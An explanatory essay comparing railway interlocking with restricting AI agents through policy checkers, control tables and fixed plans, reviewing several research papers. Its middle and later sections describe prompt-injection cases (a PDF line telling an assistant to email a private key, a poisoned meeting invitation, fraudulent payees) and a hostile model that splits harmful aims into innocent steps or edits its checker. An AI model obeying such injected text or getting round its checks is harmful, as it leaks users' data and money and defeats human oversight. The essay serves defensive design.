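# Restricting what an AI agent can do, with railway interlocking as the model

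## What a railway interlocking does and what an AI agent's action space is

A railway interlocking is the mechanism that stops a signaller from setting signals and points in conflicting ways. Points (called switches in the US) are movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, and a signal shows the driver whether to stop or proceed. Engineers built the first interlockings from iron rods and plates in the 1840s and 1850s, but most new ones are software.

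An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, such as reading a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. Its developers can restrict it much as an interlocking restricts a signaller, by listing the permitted actions beforehand, checking them, and having ordinary software block the rest. Railways have used this kind of restriction for more than 150 years, and their accident reports cover collisions that happened because it was missing as well as some that it could not have prevented.

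### A junction before interlocking

Where a branch leaves a main line, a set of points determines which way a train goes, and signals control when it may proceed. On early railways a man walked to the points and moved them by hand, and working the signals was a separate job. C. F. Adams, in a book that LitRes reproduces, found busy American city stations still working this way after thirty years, with switches that had no connection to one another. J. B. Calvert observes in *Principles of Interlocking* (2004) that a man standing at the points could see that the rails had closed properly and was unlikely to move them under a passing train. But nothing linked his work to the signals. Richard Rapier's *On the Fixed Signals of Railways* (1874) records a case at East Retford where a train got the signal to start while the points in front of it were still open.

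To save walking, railways brought the levers together on a raised platform and ran rods out to the points. This made matters worse in some ways. The signaller could pull the wrong lever, since nothing about a lever showed what it moved. He could no longer see whether distant points had closed. Two men at the same levers might work against each other. Calvert remarks that most of the possible lever settings were useless and many were dangerous.

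### How a lever frame blocks a conflict

A lever frame holds a row of levers, each with two positions, normal (back in the frame) and reversed (pulled forward). In the tappet design, which James Deakin of the signal makers Stevens & Sons invented in 1870, each lever moves a notched metal blade. Bars run across the blades and carry wedges, called tappets, that fit into the notches. Pulling a lever slides its blade, and the edge of the notch pushes a tappet sideways. This shifts the whole bar, so that a second tappet on it enters a notch in another lever's blade. That lever then cannot move until the first one goes back.

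Calvert works through a simple junction with five levers. Lever 5 moves the points. Lever 1 clears the signal for a train going straight on, and lever 2 clears the signal for a train taking the branch. Levers 3 and 4 clear the signals for trains coming the other way, from the main line and the branch respectively. Pulling lever 1 locks levers 2, 3 and 4 in their normal position and holds the points for the main line. Pulling lever 2 locks levers 3 and 4 in their normal position and holds the points for the branch. Lever 3 can be pulled only when the points are set for the main line, and lever 4 only when they are set for the branch. Five levers with two positions each have 32 combinations, and these rules allow six. Two of the six have every signal at danger, and the other four have exactly one signal clear, with the points set for it.

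The locking also fixes the order of work. To switch from a main-line train to a branch train, the signaller must first return signal 1 to danger, which frees the points lever, and then move the points, which frees lever 2. Rapier based his definition of interlocking on this order. He called points and signals "connected" if they merely move together, and "interlocked" if a signal cannot begin to clear until the points have finished moving and the points cannot begin to move until every signal concerned is fully at danger.

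Small details of the mechanism turned out to matter. All the locks have to engage in the first part of a lever's travel and release only in the last part. Otherwise a signaller could pull two conflicting levers at once and move both part of the way. In Michael Lane's 1865 frame for the Great Western Railway, the locks moved in step with the lever throughout its travel, so pulling two conflicting levers together would at best have jammed the frame.

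### From iron bars to software

Who invented interlocking depends on the definition. In 1843, at Bricklayers' Arms Junction in London, Charles Hutton Gregory arranged the foot stirrups that worked the signals so that pressing one blocked the others. The operator worked the points with hand levers on the same platform, but these were not linked to the stirrups, so he could still set signals that conflicted with the points. After the East Retford incident, in 1852, the railway there fixed a bar with a hole in it to the points. The signal rod could drop through the hole only when the points were set correctly, and it then held them in place.

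In 1856 John Saxby, a foreman carpenter at the Brighton railway works, took out the patent usually credited as the first for interlocking. His frame put the points and signal levers in one row, but a single pull moved the points and the matching signals together. Rapier defines this as connection rather than interlocking, and says engineers gave it up because the signal sometimes moved when the points did not. Calvert dates the first modern interlocking to 1859 at Willesden Junction, where Colonel Yolland, the government's inspecting officer, refused to approve the layout until the company interlocked it. Saxby's 1860 frame was of the modern type.

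The frames then spread quickly. The London and North Western Railway had about 13,000 levers by 1873, and an 1899 New Zealand parliamentary paper (held by the National Library of New Zealand) gives the same company 36,000 levers in 1,600 signal boxes. Publicity helped, because the form attached to the *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, &c.) 1873* made companies count the places where they had, and had not, interlocked their points and signals. Legal force was weaker, because the Board of Trade, which supervised railways, could delay the opening of a new line until it met the Board's requirements but had no such power over lines already open. Francis Channing, a member of Parliament who wanted this changed, called the difference illogical, since passengers ran the same risks on both (*Bill 97 Second Reading*, in Hansard, the official record of debates).

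In the twentieth century, relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets, replaced the iron bars. The American firm General Railway Signal built the first all-relay interlocking in 1929 at Lincoln, Nebraska. In the 1980s British Rail and two manufacturers developed Solid State Interlocking, which runs the same kind of logic on microprocessors. A signaller at a modern panel can request a whole route, which is a defined path from one signal to the next, including the required position of every set of points. The equipment clears the signal only if every condition listed for that route in the control table is met. Usually one condition is that the track circuits, which are electrical circuits through the rails, detect no train in the way.

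### Armagh and the Act of 1889

Popular histories often link interlocking to the accident near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, on 12 June 1889. The two are connected only through Parliament's response to the accident.

Major-General C. S. Hutchinson described the accident in the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*. An excursion train of 15 vehicles, full of Sunday school children, stalled just short of the top of a long hill. The railway official in charge, a chief clerk named Elliott, decided to divide the train and take the front part on first. The train's vacuum brake was not automatic, so uncoupling the front part left the ten rear carriages held only by one hand brake and some stones behind the wheels. When the front part rolled back slightly, the rear carriages began to move. They ran about a mile and a half down the hill and struck the next passenger train,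 which had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the first. Hutchinson counted 78 dead by early July, 22 of them aged 15 or under. The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* puts the final toll at 88.

Hutchinson concluded that an automatic brake, which applies itself when a train comes apart, would almost certainly have prevented the collision. He thought the block system would have made it much less severe. That system divides a line into sections and admits one train at a time to each, so the second train would still have been at the platform. His conclusions do not mention a lack of interlocking, which would probably not have helped, because no signaller had set points and signals against each other. Fifteen years earlier, Rapier had explained that interlocking guards against the mistakes of the people who work the points and signals. He wrote that the only safeguard against the mistakes of train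 crews was the block system, together with signals that drivers could see well in advance.

The Regulation of Railways Act 1889 nevertheless let the Board of Trade order any passenger railway to adopt all three measures: the block system, interlocking of points and signals, and automatic continuous brakes. Introducing the Bill, the minister, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, cited Armagh for brakes and block working, but for interlocking he cited one collision from the previous year (Hansard, August 1889). The Act empowered the Board to issue orders but imposed no duty on companies directly, which the minister still had to explain in 1892 (Hansard). At the end of 1890, the company that owned the Armagh line had met the interlocking requirement in only 125 of 473 cases, and it had 18 months from November 1890 to finish, according to Hansard. The Board authorised it to raise £60,220 for interlocking,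 block working and brakes together.

### Agents, tool calls and action spaces

The model in an AI agent only produces output, usually text. A surrounding program gives it a task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. A tool call is a request by the agent to run a particular software function with particular inputs, such as a request to refund £20 on order 4471. The program reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then produces its next request, and this repeats until the task ends. The agent can affect the outside world only through that program, much as the points at an interlocked junction can be moved only through the frame.

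The action space is the set of all actions the agent can carry out. A general command line is a single tool that takes a line of text, but it makes the action space enormous because that text can start almost any program on the machine. The agent could copy a folder, delete it, send its contents to a stranger or install new software. An agent for a shop's returns desk might instead have three functions: look up an order, refund an order by up to £50, and pass the case to a member of staff. Anyone could read that list in a minute and think about what might go wrong with each entry.

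So the width of an action space depends less on the number of tools than on how much freedom their inputs leave and what the account behind each tool has permission to access. An email function that lets the agent choose the recipient and wording can send any secret the agent has read to any address. The same function can do much less if the recipient is fixed as the customer on the order. The five-lever junction has 32 possible settings before locking and six after, but nobody could list every command an agent might enter at a command line.

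Developers can narrow an agent's action space by leaving out tools. They can also put a policy checker between the model and its tools. The checker is ordinary software that allows or refuses each proposed tool call by fixed rules. The strictest form is default deny, in which the checker refuses any call the rules do not expressly permit.

### Trained behaviour and enforced limits

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to make harmful outputs less likely and cautious ones more likely. The effect can be large, but training doesn't change what the model's tools can do. The model may still output a command to delete a folder, because the situation was unlike anything in training or because a web page the agent read contained text posing as an instruction (an attack known as prompt injection). If the agent has an unrestricted command line, the program will run that command. Written instructions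 to the model, such as "never refund more than £50", have the same limitation, since they work only if the model follows them. If the program enforces the £50 limit, no output of the model can get a larger refund through that function.

Armagh shows the same difference with people rather than a model. The company's rules required guards to stay in the van of a heavy train on a hill until they were sure the brake would hold, and to go back 1,200 yards to stop any following train. Hutchinson's report for the Board of Trade quotes both rules and describes how Elliott disregarded them to try to save time. The driver, Thomas McGrath, at first objected to taking 15 vehicles because his instructions said 13. The station-master answered that other drivers did not grumble about excursion trains, and McGrath went. Mild pressure was enough to sway both Elliott, who had long experience of running excursion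 trains, and McGrath, who had been a driver for only two years. An automatic brake would have gone on when the carriages parted, whatever anyone on the train had decided.

Enforced limits cover only what somebody thought to put in them. A frame will let a signaller send an express down the wrong line, provided the points and signals agree. The returns agent can repeatedly refund £50 to the wrong customer. Choosing among permitted actions still takes good judgement, so a developer who narrows an agent's tools has no reason to stop training it well.

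### Three questions about any such restriction

The value of confining an agent this way depends on whether the restriction removes whole classes of hazard, how much useful work it prevents, and whether it lasts.

The five-lever frame completely removes one class of hazard as long as its parts are sound, but it does nothing about runaway carriages. We therefore learn little from a claim that an agent is "restricted" unless we know which hazard can no longer happen.

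It is hard to predict how much a restriction will limit what a system can usefully do. Early railways avoided facing points, where an oncoming train can go either of two ways, because a mistake there could derail a fast train or send it onto an occupied track. A slow goods train therefore had to run past its siding, stop and back in, which Rapier says frequently took ten minutes. Once facing points were interlocked with the signals and locked in place, the same train could clear the main line without stopping. The restriction made a useful action safe enough to allow. Whether narrowing an AI agent's tools brings similar gains or mostly removes abilities has to be measured.

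The early frames wore out sooner than their makers expected. Signallers leaned on blocked levers hard enough to damage the locking, and Rapier reports that worn parts often left levers imperfectly locked. Restrictions also weakened through habit. Channing told the Commons that several important lines were reported as working the absolute block system while their staff let trains into occupied sections under a "warning arrangement". At Chester, two excursion trains advanced on converging tracks under that arrangement and collided.

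## Deciding which hazards a fixed set of actions can remove

Anyone who wants to restrict a system to a list of permitted actions first has to sort the system's hazards. Enforcing the list removes those that can arise only through an action outside it, but stricter enforcement does nothing about those that can arise while every action taken is on the list.

### What an interlocking excludes and what it leaves

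On a railway, it is fairly clear which hazards a fixed set of actions can remove. An interlocking prevents conflicting routes and wrongly set points because both hazards are combinations of signal and point settings, and the interlocking controls all the signals and points involved.

Interlocking cannot prevent a driver from passing a red signal, a train from taking a curve too fast, or a rail from breaking. In each of these cases, the signals and points may be exactly as the control table requires. A rail that breaks right through often interrupts the track circuit, which then shows the track as occupied, but this is only a side effect. Railways deal with these hazards by other means, such as automatic braking and regular track inspection.

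A proof of railway safety also has to define which hazards it covers. In *A Mathematical Model for Railway Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Hoover (1996) calls a state of the railway hazardous if two trains overlap or if a train is on track that the points are not set for. Each train has a "safe area", the track it may currently occupy. A state is safe if every train lies within its own safe area, no safe area runs over points set against the train, and no two safe areas overlap. Hoover proves that under the block system every permitted change to a safe state produces another safe state, so a railway that starts safe stays safe regardless of the order in which permitted changes happen.

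The proof assumes that signals work correctly and that an emergency brake stops any train that passes a red signal before it crosses another block. The model leaves out speed, distance and time. Hoover therefore assumes away the dangers of overrunning and speeding, and other equipment has to make that assumption true. The proof also doesn't guarantee that trains arrive, because a railway that kept every signal red forever would satisfy it.

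Developers of AI agents have less to start from than railway engineers, who had decades of accident reports. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) observed that the leading AI companies did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. Mylius proposes using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for systematically finding how a complex system can become unsafe. Without such an analysis, a developer may perfectly enforce a list of permitted actions without knowing which hazards it was supposed to exclude.

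### The guarantee for an agent

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state formally what a restriction on an agent can promise. Their "finite action calculus" has four parts. *A* is a finite set of action types, such as "read document" or "send email". *T* is a type system, which lays down what kind of value each input may take. *P* is a set of policy rules. The last part, σ, is an authorisation function, which takes a proposed action, its inputs and the context, and returns one of two answers:

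σ: *A* × *T* × Context → {allow, deny}

The context includes who is asking, which session the request belongs to and how sensitive the data is. The model proposes an action from *A* in a fixed format, and a policy checker that contains no language model computes σ. If the result is "allow", separate trusted software turns the proposal into a real tool call.

According to the theorem, if σ is deterministic and correctly implemented, and every action must pass through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is outside *A* or for which σ returns "deny". Bhattarai and Vu illustrate this with a research assistant that has six action types. One rule forbids it to email anything marked confidential unless a separate step has declassified it. An attacker hides a line in a PDF telling the assistant to email out a private key. The model may well propose that email, but the checker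 blocks it.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. It doesn't depend on how capable the model is or what it has read, so a more persuasive text doesn't help an attacker get around it. To do harm, the attacker must break one of the theorem's conditions or use actions that the rules allow.

*LeanGuard* (2026) describes a checker whose rules are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. On the agent benchmark τ²-bench, agents running on five different models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. On another benchmark, DTap, the checker cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. The theorem covers forbidden calls but not attacks that succeed through permitted calls, which are the most likely explanation for the remaining 5.9%. Bhattarai and Vu claim only "authorization security", meaning that forbidden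 actions do not happen, and say that this falls short of overall safety.

### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

Every action must pass the checker, and the actions must be narrow enough to check meaningfully. A tool that runs any Python program adds only one action type to the finite set, but it is too broad, as is a general command line. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) barred such a tool from one of their test suites for *Sapien*, a Google project that checks whole sequences of tool calls. They say that checkers like theirs work best when the agent has narrow, well-defined tools.

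The checker must also be correct, including its code, the rules it enforces and any records it uses. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that consults a record of earlier events. Its guarantee depends on the record being faithful and the rules expressing what the user intended. The guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the rules permit.

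A rule can also be recorded correctly but never reach the tool. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records both limits correctly, but the system then issues the agent a credential that says only that it may send mail. The mail service accepts this credential as valid and would deliver any message to anyone, so the restriction is lost even though each part worked correctly.

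Finally, the model must be unable to alter the checker. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suppose an adversarial model that is more capable than its supervisors, knows all the rules and is looking for a way round them. They still have to assume that it can act only through the checker and can't rewrite the rules. Palumbo and colleagues likewise exclude any policy that authorises actions that could change the policy. An agent with permission to edit any file on a machine could break this condition without making a forbidden call if one of those files contains the rules.

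These conditions are much easier to inspect than a model's behaviour, because they concern ordinary software and a written list. But they are assumptions, and a developer who says that an agent "cannot" do something is claiming that they all hold.

### Where this stands among ways of controlling risk

Safety engineers rank the ways of dealing with a hazard. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, published by the US public health agency, gives five for workplaces, starting with the most effective:

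1. Elimination removes the hazard, for instance by no longer using a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces it with something safer.
3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep it away from people.
4. Administrative controls are procedures, training and limits on who may go where.
5. Personal protective equipment is what workers wear.

The first three rank higher because they depend much less on what people do from day to day.

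A bridge that carries one railway over another eliminates the conflict between their trains. An interlocking at a level junction is an engineering control, because the tracks still cross and the mechanism keeps the trains apart. A rule that the signaller must look twice before pulling a lever is an administrative control.

Restrictions on agents rank at different levels on the same scale. Giving an agent no email tool, and no other route to one, is elimination, because the agent then cannot send email. Replacing a general payment tool with a refund function that stops at £50 is substitution. Putting a policy checker in front of a powerful tool is an engineering control, since the tool can still do the damage if the checker fails. CDC says that the best engineering controls prevent users from interfering with them, which for an agent means that the model cannot alter the checker.

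Giving the model written instructions and asking a person to approve each step are both procedures. Training the model is probably one too, since CDC counts worker training as an administrative control, though a developer can change a model far more thoroughly than an employer can change a worker.

So before writing rules for a tool, a developer should ask whether the task needs it. If it doesn't, leaving the tool out is better than guarding it, because a faulty checker then can't bring the hazard back. CDC adds that elimination is hard to introduce into an existing process but may be the simplest and cheapest option at the design stage.

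### Harm done through permitted actions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show what one of its design patterns can and cannot protect. A user asks an agent that can read and write both email and calendar to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. Before reading any outside data, the agent commits to two calls. The first reads today's calendar, and the second sends an email to John Doe's address, with the message left blank for now. The surrounding program then keeps the agent from departing from that plan.

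Now suppose an attacker has sent the user a meeting invitation with instructions hidden in its description, which the agent reads during the first call. The instructions cannot make the agent search the inbox, because the plan has no such call, or send the email anywhere else, because the plan fixes the address. But the model writes the message after reading the calendar, so the hidden instructions can control what it says. John Doe might get an email from his own employee saying that the afternoon's meeting is off or that a certain invoice must be paid today.

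A stricter design would have ordinary code copy the calendar entries into the email. Hidden instructions could then no longer delete or reword a real meeting, but the attacker's invitation would still appear on the list, because it is also a calendar entry. Tiffany and colleagues use another partial remedy for messages like this: a second model checks whether the email faithfully summarises its source. The same hidden text may also cause the second model to make a mistake. Even then, the attacker controls only the wording, because fixed rules still determine the recipient. A type system cannot distinguish a true summary from a false one, because both are just text.

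An action can also be harmless in its content but wrong for the purpose. Tiffany and colleagues point out that sending money is right if the user asked for a refund to last week's sender, and theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A single list of permitted tools for all tasks must allow both payments or block both. Their system therefore has a language model write new rules for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything else. These rules fit the task much better, but unlike the rules of an interlocking, they take effect without anyone examining them first.

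Rules made for a task still can't correct mistakes or ambiguity in the user's request. If the user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, the rules allow the deletion. If the user says "reply to Bob" and there are two Bobs in the inbox, the rules may permit a reply to either. A checker also can't make an agent do its task. If hidden text persuades the agent to give up, the agent makes no forbidden call, much as a railway with every signal set to stop is safe in Hoover's sense.

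### Why single actions are not enough

Actions that are each permitted can also do harm in combination. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item. It delegates the job to two other agents and allows each of them one purchase. Both stay within their limit, and the user ends up with two items. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, an agent reads a document from an outside supplier, then a sensitive internal file, and then tries to email somebody outside the company. Each step may be fine on its own, but the email is dangerous because the document could have contained instructions for the agent, and the agent now has sensitive information to leak. Wu and colleagues expect a hostile model to deliberately split a harmful aim into steps that look innocent.

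Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, generalizes this into an argument for limiting sequences of actions. Developers can keep obviously dangerous actions out of the action space, so that each remaining action is acceptable by itself in normal circumstances. But a long series of acceptable actions can put the world into an abnormal state, where the next ordinary action does serious harm. Osogami worries about human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, but the argument applies equally to an unwanted second purchase.

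Railways largely avoid this problem. In Hoover's model, the relevant state is small, consisting of where the trains are, how the points are set and what the signals show. Every permitted change keeps that state safe, so any sequence of permitted changes does too, and nobody needs to check the sequences. An agent that works with email, websites and other people's software has no comparable state, although its own actions are recorded. Osogami argues that the relevant features of such an environment are hard even to define, and that the agent observes only a small part of them.

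One response is to have the checker keep a record of earlier events. In an example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), the checker refuses a tool call unless the agent has already called the tool that confirms the user's identity. Palumbo and colleagues record which earlier events may have influenced each later one. Their checker blocks an outgoing email if both an untrusted source and a secret may have influenced it, however many steps came between.

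*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why the history matters with two recorded banking runs. In both, the agent makes the same three calls, to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In one run the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears among the past transactions, while in the other it goes to an attacker whose account number appears only in the text of an email. A checker that looks only at the last call cannot tell which payee is the attacker.

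Rules of this sort are hard to make precise. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, against five general rules, such as one that forbids destructive actions without prior approval. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, a narrower rule flagged a transfer only if the payee was absent from earlier account data. It cut false alarms from 44% of harmless runs to 24%, but detection of attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. With only 25 harmless banking runs, the false-alarm rates are rough, but false alarms also fell in a pool of 700 runs from many models.

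Tiffany and colleagues tested more directly whether rules about sequences remove hazards. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the rules allowed any series of calls that reached the attacker's goal. This is similar to checking all 32 settings of a five-lever frame, though with agents it took both automated search and human judgement.

| Tasks | Attacks blocked by a list of permitted tools | Attacks blocked by rules on order and inputs |
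|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: short tasks, 949 attacks | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon: long tasks, 212 attacks | 32% | 65% |

The plain list did badly on the long tasks because the attacks there used tools that the task needed. Rules on order and inputs blocked twice as many attacks but still let about a third through. On both benchmarks, more than four-fifths of the attacks that got past these rules depended on the meaning of text. Most of these worked like the corrupted schedule email, through content that the agent was allowed to write.

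Checking is also limited in principle. Bhattarai and Vu concede that deciding whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe is related to the halting problem. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A checker can still decide whether a sequence breaks a particular rule. Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a database language in which every query over a finite set of facts gets a definite answer. So developers can forbid only the sequences they have thought to describe, rather than harmful sequences in general.

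Osogami suggests a cruder limit that doesn't require anyone to describe the harm. An agent may take up to *T* actions in a row without human involvement once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. After *T* actions, it must stop or consult a person. The developer would give a regulator the list of actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. This would slow the spread of autonomous agents, as Osogami intends.

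The evidence would be difficult to gather. Ten possible actions can form 100,000 different sequences of five and ten billion of ten, so testing "all sequences" could only mean testing a sample. The length of a sequence is also only a rough measure of its danger, as Osogami admits, and a limit on length that allowed useful work would still allow two purchases. Much also depends on whether running a whole program counts as one action.

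The counting is even harder when several agents work together. Osogami would count their actions jointly, which is possible if one controller directs them all or if they report to one another. Osogami has no solution for cases where agents with different owners combine their actions by chance.

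## Writing the table of permitted actions

Once a developer has decided which hazards to exclude, someone has to list the actions the system permits and the conditions for each. Railways do this in a control table, which sets out the conditions for each route. The logic is easiest to see at a junction small enough for its whole table to be written out.

### Three levers, eight settings

Suppose a branch line joins a main line at one set of points, and each line has a signal just before the junction. Lever 1 clears the main-line signal, lever 2 moves the points, and lever 3 clears the branch signal. The points connect either the main line (lever 2 normal) or the branch (lever 2 reversed) to the single track ahead.

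| Main signal (lever 1) | Points (lever 2) | Branch signal (lever 3) | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Main line | Stop | Yes | Only the main-line train may go, and the points suit it |
| Stop | Main line | Stop | Yes | No train may go |
| Stop | Branch | Stop | Yes | No train may go |
| Stop | Branch | Clear | Yes | Only the branch train may go, and the points suit it |
| Clear | Branch | Stop | No | The main-line train would run into points set against it |
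| Stop | Main line | Clear | No | The branch train would run into points set against it |
| Clear | Main line | Clear | No | Both trains could reach the same track at once |
| Clear | Branch | Clear | No | Both trains could reach the same track at once |

The first four rows are the permitted ones, and each differs from the next by one lever, so a legal movement of a single lever always goes one row up or down. That gives six legal movements, three in each direction. A signaller could try to move any of the three levers in each of the four permitted settings, which makes twelve movements, so the locking has to block the other six. To let a branch train follow a main-line train, the signaller must put lever 1 back, pull lever 2 and then pull lever 3. Sydney Trains' *NPR 738 Operating powered interlocking machines* (2018) gives the same order for modern equipment, where the signaller sets the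 points, checks their indicator lights and then clears the signal.

Two rules produce the whole pattern. Pulling lever 1 locks the points for the main line, and pulling lever 3 locks them for the branch. No rule needs to mention both signals, because the points cannot lie both ways at once. *Principles of Interlocking* explains that each rule also has a converse. Since pulling lever 1 locks the points for the main line, setting them for the branch locks lever 1. The same piece of locking therefore stops the signaller from moving the points under a clear signal or clearing the signal over the wrong points.

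Listing every setting becomes impractical as levers are added. In *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, Rapier recommends ten levers for an ordinary junction of two double-track lines, and ten levers have 1,024 settings. He also describes a frame of 80 levers at Lincoln, which had more than a million billion billion settings, although trains arrived and left there in only twelve directions.

### From settings to routes

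Engineers write the table by route. An early one, in *Report of Mr. Howe on Railway Switches, etc*, has a row for each line through a double junction and lists the levers to pull for that line, such as levers 2 and 3 for the main line in one direction.

A modern table lists conditions instead of levers. According to *Signal Stick Circuit*, a page on Railway Signalling Concepts, a website for signalling engineers, a row contains the points the route requires, the track circuits that must be clear, and the conflicting routes. At the three-lever junction, the row for the branch route would require points set for the branch, no train on the points or the track just beyond them, and no main-line route in force.

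Some conditions concern track that the train is not supposed to use. "Overlap" points lie beyond the signal at the end of the route, where the train would go if it failed to stop. "Flank" points lie on a neighbouring track and can turn a stray vehicle away from the side of the train. These conditions are easy to forget because a train that runs as planned never passes over either set of points.

Transport for NSW's *Signalling Control Systems* (2011), a specification from the Australian state of New South Wales, requires every design to match its control table. To request a route, the signaller presses a button at its start and another at its end. The equipment checks that no conflicting route is in force and that all the points are either in the right position or free to move there. It then moves the points and clears the signal if the line ahead is clear. If there is a conflict, it is "impossible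 to call the route", and the signaller has to ask again later.

If an engineer leaves a whole route out of a control table, nobody can set that route and the railway loses a movement, but a single condition missing from a row can let the signal clear when it should not. One protection is to write the same information twice. Railway Signalling Concepts' *Railway Signalling Points control table* describes a separate table that lists, for each set of points, the routes that lock it in either position. Engineers compare this table with the route table to find any condition missing from only one of them.

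### A table for cancelling airline reservations

An agent needs the same kind of table for its tool calls. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes one as a plan made of states, tool calls and guards. A state is a stage of the job and offers one or more tool calls. A guard is a condition on earlier results that decides which state may come next.

Their main example is an agent that cancels airline reservations with four tools. One looks up a reservation, one checks that the passenger has not flown any of its flights, one calculates the hours since booking, and one cancels. An agent that calls each tool once can do so in 24 different orders. The lookup must come before the time calculation, which needs the booking time, and the cancellation must come last. Three orders remain:

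1. Look up, check flown flights, calculate the time, cancel.
2. Look up, calculate the time, check flown flights, cancel.
3. Check flown flights, look up, calculate the time, cancel.

In the fuller rules that He and colleagues used for testing, the check takes the list of flights from the reservation. The lookup therefore also has to come before the check, which rules out the last of these orders.

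The right order is not enough, because an agent could make the check, learn that the passenger has already flown, and cancel anyway. It could also check one reservation and cancel another. The rule therefore covers the order, the reservation and the result:

∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*d*: No-Flown. *d* ≺ *c* ∧ *d*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *d*.result = true

In words, every cancellation *c* needs an earlier check *d*, on the same reservation, that found no flown flights. A plan that follows this rule, and another that allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, looks like this:

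| State | Permitted tool call | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Go to "Check flown" |
| Check flown | Check for flown flights | None flown: go to "Check age". Otherwise refuse the request |
| Check age | Calculate hours since booking | Go to "Check rules" |
| Check rules | None | 24 hours or less: go to "Cancel". Otherwise refuse the request |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Finish |

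He and colleagues also show a faulty plan, which goes straight from "Look up" to "Check age". It would handle most requests correctly, but a passenger who booked last night and flew this morning could cancel the reservation this afternoon, because the booking is less than 24 hours old.

Soteria catches the mistake before any tool runs. Plans cannot loop back to an earlier state, so a verifier can follow every path to its end and log the calls on it. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains one cancellation and no check for flown flights, which breaks the rule. The verifier rejects the plan and reports which rule it broke, and the model that wrote the plan tries again, up to eight times in the main tests.

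A correct plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so Soteria also enforces limits while the agent works. In strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan lists for the current state. In one run that He and colleagues show, the model tries to cancel a booking straight after the lookup. The program refuses and returns a list of the available calls. The model then makes the check, finds that the booking is 12 hours old, and cancels it.

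In guided mode, the model receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as the work proceeds, but the model may depart from the plan. A runtime monitor provisionally adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls and tests the rules against the longer record. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the model. Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, and the monitor checks those when the task ends.

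Suppose the passenger also asks the agent to look up a second reservation. Once the plan has reached "Cancel", strict mode refuses the extra lookup because it is not on the list. Guided mode allows it because no rule forbids it. Guided mode is more useful here, but it gives up default deny. If no rule covers a dangerous tool, strict mode still blocks the tool unless a plan includes it, while guided mode lets the agent use it freely. He and colleagues try to prevent such gaps by going through the airline's policy clause by clause to check that each enforceable restriction has a rule. In their tests on 207 tasks, no run under the monitor broke a written rule.

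The rules correspond more closely to a control table than the plans do, because people check them in advance and reuse them for every request. A language model writes a new plan for each request, much as a signaller decides on an order of moves. Writing the rules took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks, and the airline tasks needed 24 rules.

### How much to leave to the model

Other designs are stricter or looser than Soteria's two modes. The strictest is a fixed list. In what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one of several prepared actions and never sees the result. An airline's version might display a booking or open the cancellation page. Because the model never reads bookings, instructions hidden in one cannot affect it, but it also can't do anything that depends on what a booking contains unless the developer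 puts the whole decision into ordinary code behind one of the actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues matched this pattern to only two of the ten applications they worked through, a customer service chatbot and an assistant that finds and moves files.

A plan fixed in advance, like the one for the schedule email to John Doe, allows work with several steps. Text in a reservation then can't add a tool call, though it can still alter the inputs of a planned one. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend giving each step only the tool it needs, so that an agent cannot send an email while it is adding up costs. They also point out that an agent will follow a flawed plan unless it can replan. But replanning after reading outside data brings back some of the original risk, because hidden instructions in that data may shape the new plan.

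Some jobs can't start until a model has read untrusted text, such as an email in which a passenger gives a reservation number. The dual LLM (large language model) pattern divides such a job between two models. One reads the email but has no tools, while the other plans the work and calls the tools but never sees the email. Ordinary software stores the reservation number under a label, which the planning model uses in its tool calls. The software replaces the label with the real number only when it makes the call.

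This keeps the email's wording away from the planner, but the email can still mislead the model that reads it. If that model extracts the wrong reservation number, the planner will cancel the wrong reservation. The risk is smaller if the software accepts only very simple answers from the reading model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects invoices, in which a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so at worst a malicious file is wrongly collected as an invoice.

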